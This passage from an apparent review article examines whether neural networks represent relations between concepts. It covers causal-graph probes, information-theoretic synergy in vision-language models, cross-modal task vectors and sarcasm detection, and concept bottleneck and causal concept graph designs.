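However, a network that uses effects as evidence may still have a causal model. Someone who knows that rain wets the ground can infer rain from a puddle, and the counterfactual method above also begins by reasoning from an effect back to the chance term. A network that ignores effects, meanwhile, may have no concept of cause. In Arpit's method, the trainer decides which information shouldn't affect the answer, and a network could learn to ignore that information without representing why it should be ignored.

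### From a list of links to "causes"

Even if Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer represents the whole causal graph, it may not have a concept of "causes". The researchers used a separate probe for each weight in the graph, so the network could be storing "$V_1$ affects $V_2$" and "$V_3$ affects $V_4$" as unrelated facts. The network also never had to represent which way an arrow points, because a variable could affect only higher-numbered variables.

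A stronger experiment would include some systems in which $V_1$ causes $V_2$ and others in which $V_2$ causes $V_1$, with the same correlation, so that only interventions could distinguish them. Researchers could replace the separate probes for each arrow with a single tensor-product probe, like the one Lee and colleagues applied to Othello, which would have a vector for each variable and a vector for each role, "cause" and "effect". They could learn the role vectors from systems in which $V_3$ and $V_4$ are never directly linked, and learn the vectors for those two variables from their links to $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the probe then correctly read a new arrow between $V_3$ and $V_4$, and swapping the roles made the network reverse its answers about interventions, the network would be using a common code for causes. A network that stored each arrow as a separate fact should fail this test, even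 though it could pass the existing decoding and editing tests.

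## Do models represent how pictures and words interact?

A photo of a downpour and the caption "It's raining" evoke the same concept, which is a case of correspondence. If the caption is "Lovely weather", the photo and caption together are sarcastic. This is an example of cross-modal interaction, in which a picture and a text together mean something that neither means alone. "Illustrates" and "undercuts" are meta-concepts because they relate what a picture conveys to what a text conveys. The models that matched rows of shapes by pattern compared pictures only with other pictures. There is good evidence that vision-language models represent correspondence, but very little that they represent kinds of interaction.

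### Information that only the pair carries

Suppose a collection contains these four combinations equally often:

| Photo | Caption | Does the writer mean it literally? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | "Lovely weather" | Yes |
| Sun | "Awful weather" | No |
| Rain | "Lovely weather" | No |
| Rain | "Awful weather" | Yes |

This pattern is called exclusive or. The photo alone leaves the answer at 50:50, and so does the caption, but together they settle it. If $X_1$ is the photo, $X_2$ the caption and $Y$ the answer, then

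$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Partial information decomposition divides the total into four parts, none of them negative:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which both inputs carry. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one input, and $S$ is synergistic information, which only the pair carries. As *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) explains, the parts also have to satisfy

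$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

For the weather captions, both of these sums are 0, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

In most cases, the three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately, and their definitions disagree. Suppose the task is to report both the weather in the photo and the adjective in the caption. Each input gives 1 bit, and together they give 2. Under one definition, called $I_{\min}$, the redundancy for each possible answer is the smaller of the amounts that the two inputs reveal about it. Here each input reveals 1 bit, so $I_{\min}$ gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the photo and the caption share no information.

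Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use a definition that avoids this result. It considers every probability distribution $q$ that keeps each input's relation to the answer but lets the relation between the two inputs vary. Synergy is the information in the real distribution $p$ beyond the least that any such $q$ could give:

$$S = I_p(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_q I_q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

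In the reporting task, this gives 1 bit of unique information for each input and no synergy. It still gives 1 bit of synergy for the weather captions.

### Estimating synergy

Liang and colleagues wrote two programs to estimate the four parts. The first sorts each kind of input into clusters, counts how often each combination of clusters occurs with each answer, and finds the minimum exactly. The second uses neural networks to approximate the minimum for data that are hard to cluster, such as video. To measure a model instead of a dataset, they replaced the correct answers with the model's predictions.

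Synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about photos, and 83% in CLEVR, a collection of questions about artificial scenes. It made up about 65% in MUStARD, a collection of sarcastic and sincere video clips. But the interaction in question answering can be quite different from the interaction in sarcasm. Answering "What colour is the car?" requires both the question and the photo, but the question only determines where in the photo the model should look. Synergy measures how much the answer depends on having both inputs, and doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction.

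People also disagree about where the sarcasm is. When annotators rated how much each MUStARD clip depended on combining its inputs, their agreement was −0.04, where 0 is chance level. Liang and colleagues suggest that some annotators heard the sarcasm in the words alone.

Across ten types of model, the average estimates were 0.41 bits for redundancy, 0.37 for unique information and 0.21 for synergy. Liang and colleagues conclude that synergy is the hardest for models to capture, but the low figure may partly reflect underestimation. In artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the two programs estimated only 0.14 and 0.15. The neural program did better on artificial data with only redundant or only unique information, where it detected about half. The models were also equally accurate (68%) on data built around synergy and data built around unique information.

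### One relation for pictures and words

The best evidence of correspondence comes from task vectors, the activations that carry a relation from one prompt to another. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave models five written examples of a relation, such as "Persimmon: orange" for the colour of a food. They then transferred the task vector to a prompt that contained only a picture, such as one of another food. Hendel and colleagues had done the same with text prompts. The table shows average accuracy on six relations, including capitals, currencies and the names of young animals.

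| Source of the relation | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; always the examples' most common answer | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Written examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Picture examples in the prompt | not tested | 18% | 43% |
| Vector from picture examples | not tested | 20% | 31% |
| Vector from written examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

When the prompt contained written examples, the models often just described the picture. They must have inferred the relation from those examples, because the vector worked, but they failed to apply it to the picture without help.

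LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 are built on text-only language models, and vectors from those language models also worked on pictures, scoring 37% and 52% respectively. A text-only model has never processed a picture, so its vector for "colour of" can't depend on anything visual. A vector from an instruction such as "The color of the food:" worked about as well as one from five examples. The researchers did not test multiple-choice questions, the format change that affected function vectors most in text.

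#### Relations within a picture

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors that represent relations such as "above" and "left of". Each prompt contained a picture of six objects and the name of one of them, and the model had to name the object in the right relation to it. They used Todd and colleagues' method, with ten attention heads for each relation.

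On objects that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-VL 4B had an accuracy of 23.3% with the vectors and 21.3% with examples in the prompt. Guessing at random among the other five objects would give 20%, so neither result shows much knowledge of the relation. Accuracy rose to 72.2% after the researchers trained the vectors on 1,000 pictures, leaving the model unchanged. The model can evidently find the right object when given a suitable vector. But the vector came from this added training, so the result is weak evidence that the model computes "above" in this form on its own.

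The vectors could also be combined. Given one example of a diagonal relation, such as "above and to the right", Fu and colleagues weighted each vector $v_t$ by how probable it made the example's answer $y_1$, given the named object $x_1$:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

If "above" and "right of" each gave a probability of 0.4, and "below" and "left of" each gave 0.1, those probabilities would be the weights. On new pictures, the combined vector gave 45.1%, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt. Directions in space are therefore organised well enough to be combined. However, "above" relates two objects in a picture, and the text names only one of them.

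#### Features that link images and captions

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four models that place images and captions in a common space, including CLIP. Most features were active almost only for images or almost only for captions. To find links between them, the researchers scored each pair of features:

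$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}} z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is high when feature $i$ is active for an image and feature $j$ is active for its caption, and the second is high when their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ are similar. For example, an image feature for surfboards had links to a group of text features for related descriptions.

The autoencoder may exaggerate the separation between images and captions. It keeps only the strongest features for each input, so if images score slightly higher than captions along a direction, the feature can appear to be for images only. Many of the directions were poor at telling images from captions. The most active features were reliable across retraining. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder on one model from different random starting points, the 512 most active features matched with a similarity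 of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for all 4,096.

None of these features can represent an interaction, because the researchers processed each image and each caption separately, so an image's embedding can't depend on its caption. But comparing the two embeddings afterwards is enough to solve the weather example. If one number is +1 for sun and −1 for rain, and another is +1 for "lovely" and −1 for "awful", their product is +1 exactly when the writer means the caption literally. A model could therefore get all four cases right by measuring correspondence, without any concept of sarcasm.

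### Looking for the combination inside a model

A photo of a bicycle captioned "Lovely weather" is mismatched but not sarcastic. *PragMatch* (2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish sarcasm from such mismatches. It also tests how surface cues affect models' verdicts. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed its verdict to "sarcastic" when the researchers added "lol" to the caption, although the relation between image and text was the same. Models can also give correct verdicts but interpret the examples differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, tested 12 models on 2,409 examples and found that the models differed markedly when prompts asked them to interpret an example instead of classifying it.

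Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured synergy directly in 26 models by comparing their answers when they received both inputs, when noise replaced the picture, and when noise replaced the text. Synergy was high on general questions about pictures and on whether an object was present. It was lower on medical images, where the models relied more on the text. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy emerged mainly in the second stage of training, when developers train the language model itself on questions about images. These results show that the answers depend on combining the inputs, but they don't show which representation combines them.

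*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) applied a decomposition based on $I_{\min}$ to every layer of two LLaVA models and reached a different conclusion. In the last layer, about 82% of the information was unique to language and little was synergistic. Synergy is below 2% according to the abstract, but about 2.5% to 11% across six tasks in the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5.

A model can combine the picture and the words and still show low synergy in a late layer. Here "language" means the activations at the question's tokens, and attention can bring information from the picture to those tokens. If a model detected that "Lovely weather" was sarcastic and stored the result there, the decomposition would count it as unique to language. Wu and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as a translation of visual information into language.

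Their numbers are hard to accept as literal bits, and the researchers describe them as a proxy. On one task the four parts add up to 25.6 bits, which would require at least 50 million possible answers. The researchers also blocked all attention from the picture to the question in LLaVA-1.6, which should have reduced any information from the picture at the question's tokens. On one task, the estimate for language rose by 9.5%. Wu and colleagues call this compensation, but it could equally mean that the estimates don't track where information comes from.

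No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate heads or features that are active only when a picture and a text combine. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes heads that carry information from images to text, and *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes heads that track objects' positions and retrieve their features. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) comes closer, describing heads that attend to both image and text tokens and "likely" mediate between the two. But a head that attends to both could simply add the information from each, without responding to the combination.

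### A test for kinds of interaction

An experimenter could start by changing the photo alone, then the caption alone, then both. If $a$ is the activation of a feature at the end of the caption, the joint effect is

$$\Delta = a(\text{rain, lovely}) - a(\text{rain, awful}) - a(\text{sun, lovely}) + a(\text{sun, awful})$$

A feature that is 1 for rain and 0 otherwise gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. A feature for "lovely" also gives 0, and so does the sum of the two features. A feature that is 1 when the caption contradicts the photo gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

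A large joint effect could still come from a detector of mismatches, so the experiment needs other kinds of pair, all with the same rainy photo:

| Caption | Mismatch? | Sarcastic? | Does the writer like the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Awful weather" | No | No | No |
| "Lovely weather" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Lovely bicycle" | Yes | No | Unclear |

The first two captions have the same answer in the last column, so a feature that distinguishes them can't represent only that answer. Like the second caption, the third uses the word "lovely" and doesn't match its picture, but it isn't sarcastic. A photo of an umbrella captioned "I lost this yesterday" would add a different kind of interaction, in which the picture only shows what "this" refers to.

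The representation should then work on new content. A probe trained on weather captions should recognise sarcasm in a photo of burnt toast captioned "Chef of the year", and adding "lol" to a sincere caption should not change the probe's output. To test whether the model uses the representation, the experimenter could copy the relevant part of the activation from the toast example into a sunny photo captioned "Lovely weather", before the model reads any question. If that part represents "the words mean the opposite", the model should answer that the writer dislikes the weather. If the model starts to write about toast, the copied part also represents the content of the toast example.

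## Can relations between concepts be built into a network?

Researchers can build a relation into a network's design instead of training the network and then searching for the relation. They then know where to find it and can change it directly. Networks built this way can apply "synonym" to new pairs of words, or use a causal graph to update the concepts that depend on one that someone has corrected. But people or other models have to supply the concepts and often the graph, and some designs let information bypass both.

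### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, one network predicts which of a list of named concepts apply to an input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a model might label a photo "apple" because it detected "red" and "round". The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answers, but an expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the model then recalculates its answer.

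For an input $x$, concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and an answer $y$, the standard form assumes

$$p(y, c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) \prod_i p(c_i \mid x)$$

The product means the model predicts each concept from the photo independently of the others. It can still find both grey wings and a grey tail if the photo shows them clearly. But if an expert changes "grey wings" from no to yes, the prediction for the tail stays the same, even though birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails.

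The standard form also makes every concept a direct input to the answer, which can be misleading. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough", which might lead someone to conclude that coughing less would lower their risk.

Some later designs add links between concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that predict each concept from the previous ones in a list, and others that estimate how all the concepts correlate. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a model that learns how strongly each pair of concepts is linked and passes information between related concepts before answering. The strength of a link doesn't show whether one concept is a kind of the other or causes it.

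### Do concept-based models learn known relationships?

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether related concepts have similar vectors. They compared vectors from three methods:

- TCAV, which finds a direction in a trained network that separates examples with a concept from examples without it;
- concept embedding models, which are bottleneck models that use a vector for each concept instead of one number;
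- Concept2Vec, which learns vectors from how often concepts occur together, much as word2vec does for words.

The reference set, called the label basis, came directly from the training labels. Each concept's vector has a 1 for every training example the concept applies to and a 0 for every other example. Suppose the vectors over five birds are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for grey wings, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for a grey tail and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) for a yellow head. The vector for grey wings differs from the one for a grey tail on one bird and from the one for a yellow head on all five, so the nearest neighbour of "grey wings" is "grey tail".

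Raman and colleagues then checked whether each method gave concepts the same neighbours after retraining or after small changes to the data, and whether neighbours had similar effects on the model's answers. TCAV and concept embedding models did much worse than the reference set. On bird photos, the neighbours they gave each concept changed from one training run to the next, and the concept vectors formed no recognisable groups. Even on handwritten digits where each digit always had its own colour, concept embedding models matched digit to colour only 87% of the time on average, while the other two methods always did.

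Poor neighbours also made the final answers less accurate. After an expert corrected some concepts, the researchers filled in the others from their nearest corrected neighbours. On bird photos, this improved accuracy with the reference set but reduced it by up to 10% with vectors from TCAV or concept embedding models.

Naming the concepts is therefore not enough to make a model arrange them reliably. But the test covered only one simple kind of relationship. "White body" and "black body" are far apart in the reference set because they exclude each other, even though knowing one tells us a lot about the other. The reference set also fell short on the measures used to judge it. On a dataset of simple shapes with weakly correlated concepts, it scored below 0.5 out of 1 for robustness and faithfulness, as did every other set of vectors. The comparison left out the plain bottleneck model because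 it has no concept vectors.

### Operators for "synonym" and "same kind"

The visual concept-metaconcept learner of Han and colleagues gives each relation its own component. Concepts are vectors, and each relation is an operator, a small neural network that takes two concepts and judges whether the relation holds. Every vector defines a region of an abstract space, and the overlap between regions determines how likely one concept is to apply when another does. For concepts $a$ and $b$, the operator receives just three numbers:

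$$\text{logit}\Pr(a \mid b), \qquad \text{logit}\Pr(b \mid a), \qquad \ln\frac{\Pr(a,b)}{\Pr(a)\Pr(b)}$$

The logit function maps probabilities onto a scale with no upper or lower limit. The last number is 0 when two concepts overlap as often as chance would predict, as "red" and "cube" might. It is strongly negative for "red" and "green" if they never describe the same object, and this is a useful clue that both are colours. The first two numbers matter more for "is a kind of", because every sparrow is a bird but few birds are sparrows.

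The learner trained on questions about pictures, such as "Is there any red cube?", and on text-only questions, such as whether red and green describe the same property of objects. To test the operators on unseen pairs, the researchers left some concepts out of the training questions about relations, though the learner still saw those concepts in pictures. Both concepts in each test pair were new to the operator. Guessing would score 50%.

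| Relation | Pictures | Metaconcept learner | Operators on the raw vectors | Best text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Artificial scenes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| Same kind of property | Artificial scenes | 99.3% | 92.3% | 80.1% |
| Synonym | Everyday photos | 91.1% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Same kind of property | Everyday photos | 69.1% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Is a kind of | Birds | 94.8% | 80.1% | 75.6% |
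| Is a part of | Birds | 92.5% | 97.7% | 80.1% |

The fourth column shows the results for an earlier model after the researchers added operators that read its concept vectors directly. Most of the results are good evidence that an operator can apply a relation to new concepts, which is what a meta-concept should do. The exception is "same kind of property" in everyday photos, where the learner barely beat a model that had seen no pictures.

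The relations also helped the learner with new concepts, but mainly in simple scenes. When it was told that one word was a synonym of another, it answered questions about the new word in artificial scenes with 94.1% accuracy, without any picture questions about that word in training. In everyday photos, its accuracy was 50.5%. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes a later system, FALCON, that learns a new concept from one or a few pictures together with sentences like "X is a kind of Y".

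An operator for "causes" would need more than these three numbers. Suppose smoke occurs only where there is fire, but some fires produce no smoke. Fire is then certain given smoke, but smoke is not certain given fire. The same pattern holds for sparrows and birds, since every sparrow is a bird but not every bird is a sparrow. The operator could therefore confuse "is caused by" with "is a kind of". To separate them, it would need information about what happens to the smoke when someone puts out the fire.

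### Causal graphs among concepts

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which concepts depend on one another. The model predicts each concept from the concepts that point to it in a graph and from a vector computed from the input. To learn the graph, it starts with a weight for every possible arrow, removes weak arrows during training and penalises loops. Researchers can also fix the graph in advance. Setting a concept by hand is an intervention, as in a structural causal model, so it changes only the concepts downstream of it.

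Learning a graph hardly affected accuracy. On photos of faces, the model with a learned graph scored 78.2%, compared with 79.0% for a standard bottleneck and 79.6% for an ordinary network. Corrections became more useful, because correcting one concept could improve the model's predictions of other concepts as well as its answer. After seven corrections, accuracy on everything the researchers had not corrected rose by about 15 percentage points. The standard bottleneck needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

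Dominici and colleagues stress that the arrows describe the model's reasoning, not the world. In one graph learned from their face data, an arrow runs from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". But in one counterfactual example, adding lipstick makes the model change "not attractive" to "attractive", which requires a path in the opposite direction. A graph without loops can't contain both, so the examples presumably come from different trained models. Either direction could help a model predict facial attributes.

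#### Arrows that should match the world

De Felice and colleagues want the arrows to follow real causes. Their causally reliable bottleneck model computes each concept $V_i$ as a weighted sum of its causal parents:

$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j$$

The graph can come from experts or from an automated procedure. The automated procedure first runs an algorithm that finds the links the data support but leaves some of them without a direction. It then queries a language model with access to relevant documents ten times about each undirected link, and the majority answer either sets the link's direction or removes it.

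The language model helped a lot on one benchmark and little on others. On Sachs, a causal graph with 17 arrows, the number of mistaken arrows fell from 17 to 7. On Insurance, with 52 arrows, it fell only from 19 to 18, and on Hailfinder, with 66, it stayed at 22. These benchmarks date from 1996 to 2005, so the language model may have recalled parts of the published graphs, which would fit the causal parrots objection.

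The benefit was clearest in a test with coloured digits. All odd digits were green in training, but all even digits were green in the test. Every model at first relied on colour to tell odd from even. The language model had removed the link between colour and oddness from the causal graph, so when the researchers corrected the "number" concept, the causal model reached about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model's.

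They also simulated a hiring decision in which "attractive" affected "qualified", which in turn affected "should be hired". Once they fixed "qualified" by hand, changing "attractive" had no effect on the causal model's decision, because the model was designed so that the only path from "attractive" to "should be hired" runs through "qualified". In a standard bottleneck with a linear second step, fixing "qualified" raised the effect of "attractive" from 12.3% to 21.9%.

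#### Information that bypasses the graph

The zero applies only to the named concept. The weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ come from the photo, so a person's appearance could still influence the decision without passing through "attractive". Another experiment by De Felice and colleagues shows that information can travel this way. When they removed some concepts from a medical dataset, a standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while their own model's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. They explain that their model passes on leftover information from the input. This helps accuracy, but it means the graph doesn't show everything the answer depends on.

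High accuracy is also not evidence that the causal graph is correct. The researchers prove that their model can approximate any function whatever graph it uses, and in practice it did about as well with a learned graph as with the true one. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) replaces approximate equations with exact calculations on the graph, but a wrong arrow in the graph still leads to wrong causal conclusions.

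Another problem is that these causal graph models treat an expert's correction as an intervention. If an expert reports that the ground is wet, the model updates only the effects of wet ground, not its causes. But the report is an observation, so it should also make rain more likely. A model of correlations would update its estimate of rain, though it might also change other concepts because of a misleading correlation. De Felice and colleagues started their corrections with concepts near the top of the graph, where this limitation matters least.

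### Passing on only comparisons

Another approach builds in a way of comparing things without fixing which relations hold. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) separates a picture into objects and gives each object one vector for its appearance and another for its position. An attention layer sets its weights by comparing the objects' appearances, but the values it passes on initially contain only positions. Later layers therefore receive the results of the comparisons but not the appearances. Yang and colleagues proposed that the symbol abstraction heads in Llama 3 70B divide information in almost the same way, although nobody designed them to.

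Mondal and colleagues trained networks on problems made from five characters and tested them on 95 others. Slot abstractors scored 96.4% on same-different problems and 91.6% on match-to-sample. With ordinary attention, which passes along information about the objects' appearance, the scores fell to 80.0% and 58.2%. This is strong evidence that withholding this information helps networks apply these relations to new objects.

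Building relations into a network doesn't guarantee that it can apply every rule to new cases. On puzzles with eight possible answers, slot abstractors scored 91.6% when they had to interpolate between familiar values but 39.3% when they had to extrapolate beyond them. When training had left out rules about the colour of shapes, they scored 14.3%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

The gains in language have been small so far. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that DAT, a related design, reduced perplexity on web text from 16.94 to 16.09 in a model with 350 million parameters, and by less in larger ones. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. As with the attention heads in Llama 3, comparisons also suit "same" better than "causes", because a cause need not resemble its effect.

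### Who supplies the concepts and the graph?

A built-in relation is useful because people can inspect and change it. For example, in a model that processes invoices, an auditor could check whether there is an arrow from "approval" to "payment" and test what happens when approval is missing.

But someone has to decide what goes into the model. The metaconcept learner's questions about everyday words came from WordNet, and its bird categories from a published taxonomy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lets designers choose the links or discover them automatically. Mao and colleagues note that a fixed set of concepts can be too restrictive, and describe using language models to propose new ones. In a test with pictures of robots, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting concepts usually improved accuracy when the list contained the task's true concepts, but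 could reduce it when the list was generated automatically.

The causal designs also lack a general operator for "causes". Each arrow is a separate entry in the graph, so the network can't judge whether an arrow belongs between two concepts that aren't in the graph. In De Felice and colleagues' procedure, only the language model could make this judgement, but the built-in graph was supposed to avoid the question of whether language models have a concept of "causes".

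The success of these designs doesn't show what an ordinary network learns, either. The metaconcept learner has an operator for "synonym" because its designers built one in and trained it on questions about synonyms. A language model trained to predict text might develop something similar, store each pair of synonyms separately, or use a method that no designer has thought of. Li and Webb's experiments show that a network can develop something similar for simple patterns, since their transformers learned roles without any special architecture. For other relations, researchers still have to look inside the trained network to find out which method it uses.
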